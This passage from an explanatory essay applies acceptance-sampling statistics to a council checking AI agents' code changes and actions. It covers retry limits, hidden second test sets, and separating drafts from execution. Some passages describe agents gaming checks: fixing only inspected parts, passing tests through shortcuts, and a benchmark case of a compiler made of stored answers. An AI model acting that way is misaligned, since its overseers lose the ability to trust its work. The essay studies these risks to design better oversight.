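For the council, a lot might be the 3,000 changes that arrive in ten working days. Checking them all would take 750 hours, while checking a sample of 80 would take 20. But by relying on the sample, the council would reject about one in 20 lots in which 1% of the changes are defective, and accept almost one in four in which 5% are.

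A larger sample reduces the second risk. In the textbook's example, inspecting 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and allowing up to three defects cuts the chance of accepting a lot with 5% defects to about 8%. A lot with 1% defects still passes about 97% of the time. The council would need 33.5 hours to check a sample of that size.

Even a good lot of 3,000 changes, with 1% defects, has 30 bad ones, and the sample will miss nearly all of them. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which civilian standards have since replaced, states that choosing an acceptable level of defects does not give the contractor the right to supply any defective item. The client can still reject a bad item it finds later.

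The standard also adjusts inspection to the supplier's record. If the client rejects two of five or fewer consecutive lots, it switches to a stricter plan, and it returns to the normal plan after accepting five lots in a row. If it rejects five lots under the stricter plan, sampling stops until somebody has corrected the cause. This last rule would suit the council well, because officials would have to stop the agents and look for the cause instead of sending back one lot after another.

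### Where agents break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the client draws the sample at random. It doesn't hold if an official checks only the examples an agent mentions in its report, which may be its best work. The standard also calls for each lot to contain one type of item, made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. A lot from the council's agents might contain both a spelling correction and a rewrite of the code that takes payments, and the provider might update the model halfway through. The council can have a script pick a random sample after the agents deliver the work, and can sample the payment code separately.

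The formula also assumes that defects are independent, meaning that one bad item doesn't make the next more likely to be bad. But an agent that misreads "household" may make the same mistake in every change that involves households. A random sample from the finished lot still gives a fair estimate of how many changes are wrong, even if the errors share a cause. But the council may be misled if it checks only Monday's changes and assumes that Tuesday's are just as good.

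Software creates another kind of dependence because two changes to a program can both be sound and still fail together, as features often did in *SpecBench*, whereas a shell is good or bad on its own. Inspecting changes one at a time will not reveal these failures, so the council also has to test the whole booking page.

Suppliers are expected to adapt to acceptance sampling by improving their production. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that returned lots cost them money, which encourages this improvement. An agent loses no money when its work is rejected. It may instead adapt to the inspection, especially if it can read the checking script or if the client copies the reason for each rejection into the next prompt. It might then fix only the parts that the inspector looked at.

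The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every defect. If the inspector misses half of them, a lot with 5% defects looks like one with 2.5%, and its chance of acceptance rises from 23% to 68%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Some may have read the code carefully, but the records can't show how many did.

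### Repeated submission

Even a good test becomes unreliable if bad work can take it often enough. Suppose a test wrongly passes bad work with probability a. It correctly rejects a bad attempt with probability 1 − a, and rejects k independent bad attempts in a row with probability (1 − a)ᵏ. The chance of at least one wrong pass is therefore

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With a = 2%, the chance grows like this:

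| Bad attempts, k | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A contractor that needs a month for each attempt would take more than four years to make 50 attempts. At the 33 seconds per run in Schmalbach's pilot, an agent could make them in under half an hour. The software around an agent often runs the tests and retries automatically, so the client may see only the attempt that passed.

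The formula assumes that every attempt is bad. If some are good, the client needs to know how many of the passing attempts are wrong. Suppose an attempt is good with probability q and good work always passes. The share of passing attempts that are wrong is then

(1 − q)·a / [q + (1 − q)·a]

With a = 2%, this share is 2% if half of the agent's attempts are good, 15% if one in ten is, and 66% if one in a hundred is. The number of attempts, k, does not appear in the formula, so trying again makes a pass more likely but no more trustworthy. A pass that took 40 attempts should also make the client suspicious, because it suggests that q is low.

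Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming problems. With each model, they generated at least 200 solutions per problem for one set of problems and 50 for another, then ran the solutions that passed the ordinary tests through much more thorough hidden tests. Weaker models produced a higher share of solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

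They then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the problems that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong. For a weak model and a large penalty, the best number could be zero. The models are old, and today's would solve most of these problems at the first attempt, but the argument applies to any task that an agent often gets wrong.

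False passes were also concentrated on problems with poor tests, so the attempts were not independent. Suppose 2% of the council's tests accept anything and the rest are perfect. The average value of a is still 2%, but bad work passes on the first attempt or never, so 50 attempts carry the same risk as one. For a given average, the formula therefore overstates the risk when tests vary in quality. It can understate the risk when the agent learns from each failure, because a then rises with each attempt.

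Choosing the best of many attempts has the same flaw. Suppose honest attempts at a difficult program pass about 90% of the tests, while one attempt in 50 uses a shortcut that passes them all. If the council orders 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 64% chance that at least one uses the shortcut, in which case the council will choose a version that does. The software in *SpecBench* chose the compiler made of stored answers this way. The more versions the council compares, the more likely it is that the winner exploited a weakness in the test.

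### Limits on retries and fresh tests

Sampling has the same weakness, so industrial buyers have rules against repeated submission. If a buyer inspects 80 items and accepts the lot when at most 2 are defective, a lot with 5% defects has a 23% chance of passing. If the supplier could resubmit that lot unchanged for a new sample, the chance of passing at least once in three tries would be 54%.

For food bought by the US military, DLA Troop Support's *Comparability Procedures for Attributes Reinspection of Unreworked Lots* (2011) sets rules for inspecting a lot a second time when it has not been reworked. If the two inspections give close enough results, the original result stands, as worked examples from DLA show, so a rejected lot isn't accepted just because the second sample happens to be slightly better. The second result counts only if it differs too much from the first.

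A US military specification for semiconductors, *MIL-PRF-19500P*, is stricter. For certain tests, the manufacturer may resubmit a failed lot only once. It must first analyse every failed device, show that it can screen out the defect, and screen the entire lot again. The new sample is twice as large, and a single failure is enough to reject the lot.

The council can borrow most of this. It could allow three attempts, then have a person find out why the agent keeps failing. With a = 2%, three bad attempts have a 6% chance of producing a wrong pass. To allow 50 attempts and keep that chance below about 5%, the council would need a test that wrongly passes bad work only once in a thousand. It should also require a record of every attempt, as the disclosure rule does for federal suppliers.

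A second set of tests can reduce the risk of wrong acceptance even more. The agent could try up to 50 times against the ordinary tests, and the council could then run the second set on the first version that passes. If bad work has a 2% chance of passing each set, the chance that 50 bad attempts lead to a wrong acceptance falls from 64% to about 1.3%. This works only if the two sets have different weaknesses and the council keeps the second one hidden from the agent.

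### What cheap reruns make possible

The speed that creates these problems also lets the council reject work without worrying about a contractor's costs or a delay of several months, which few clients of human projects could do. It might set c = 0 and reject the whole lot if even one of the 80 sampled changes is bad. A lot in which 5% of the changes are defective would then pass only 2% of the time.

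This plan also rejects 55% of the lots with 1% defects. A contractor would refuse such terms or charge heavily for them. An agent can redo the lot overnight, but officials need another 20 hours to check each new lot. They would spend about 45 hours on average to get one lot with 1% defects accepted under this plan, compared with 21 under the original one.

Commissioning several versions of the same work can save checking time. The council could have three agents build the booking page separately, run the same 1,000 test bookings through all three versions, and ask an official to check only the bookings where the results differ. If the results differ for 30 bookings, the official checks 30 instead of 1,000. The comparison misses any mistake that all three versions share, so the official should also check a few bookings where the results agree.

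Automated tests can check every change, and StrongDM's run thousands of times an hour. People then need to sample changes only for faults that take human judgement to find. The council might test all 300 daily changes for broken bookings and have officials read a random few for confusing wording. Adding tests helps only if they check for something the existing tests don't.

The council can also slow the agents down. For example, it could stop them whenever 80 changes are waiting for a person to check. It would lose some output, but unchecked changes are of uncertain value. He and colleagues recommend planning capacity for reviewing changes as carefully as capacity for writing them, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. The council might let through corrections to a help page, but never changes to the code that stores addresses.

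### Actions that nobody can undo

A client can reject a lot only if it can send the lot back. If the council finds a bad change to the booking page, it can usually restore the previous version. But if an agent has emailed 3,000 residents and 1% of the messages give the wrong collection day, 30 households have already been misinformed. Sampling the messages after they are sent can help the council estimate how many were wrong, but it can't prevent the errors from reaching residents.

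Even very rare mistakes are a problem, because agents act so often. If an agent deletes the wrong record once in every 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one such deletion in 3,000 actions is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. A sample of 80 actions would almost certainly include no wrong deletions. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the council would have to check about 30,000 actions and find no mistakes. The Department of Defense's sampling plans do not cover lower rates, and the standard warns against using them where buyers expect only a few defects per million.

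For many actions, the council can separate preparation from execution. The agent could write all 3,000 emails as drafts, and officials could sample them as a lot and reject the lot as often as they like. Software would send the emails only after an official had accepted the lot.

Sampling the drafts still lets some mistakes through, which may be tolerable for a wrong collection day but not for a message that reveals one resident's address to another. To prevent such a leak, the council needs to check every message, preferably with software that blocks any containing somebody else's address. For deletions, it can keep a backup that the agent has no permission to change, so that a wrongly deleted record can be restored with an hour's work. Where neither a block nor a backup is possible, an official has to approve each action, so the agent can work only as fast as the official can read.
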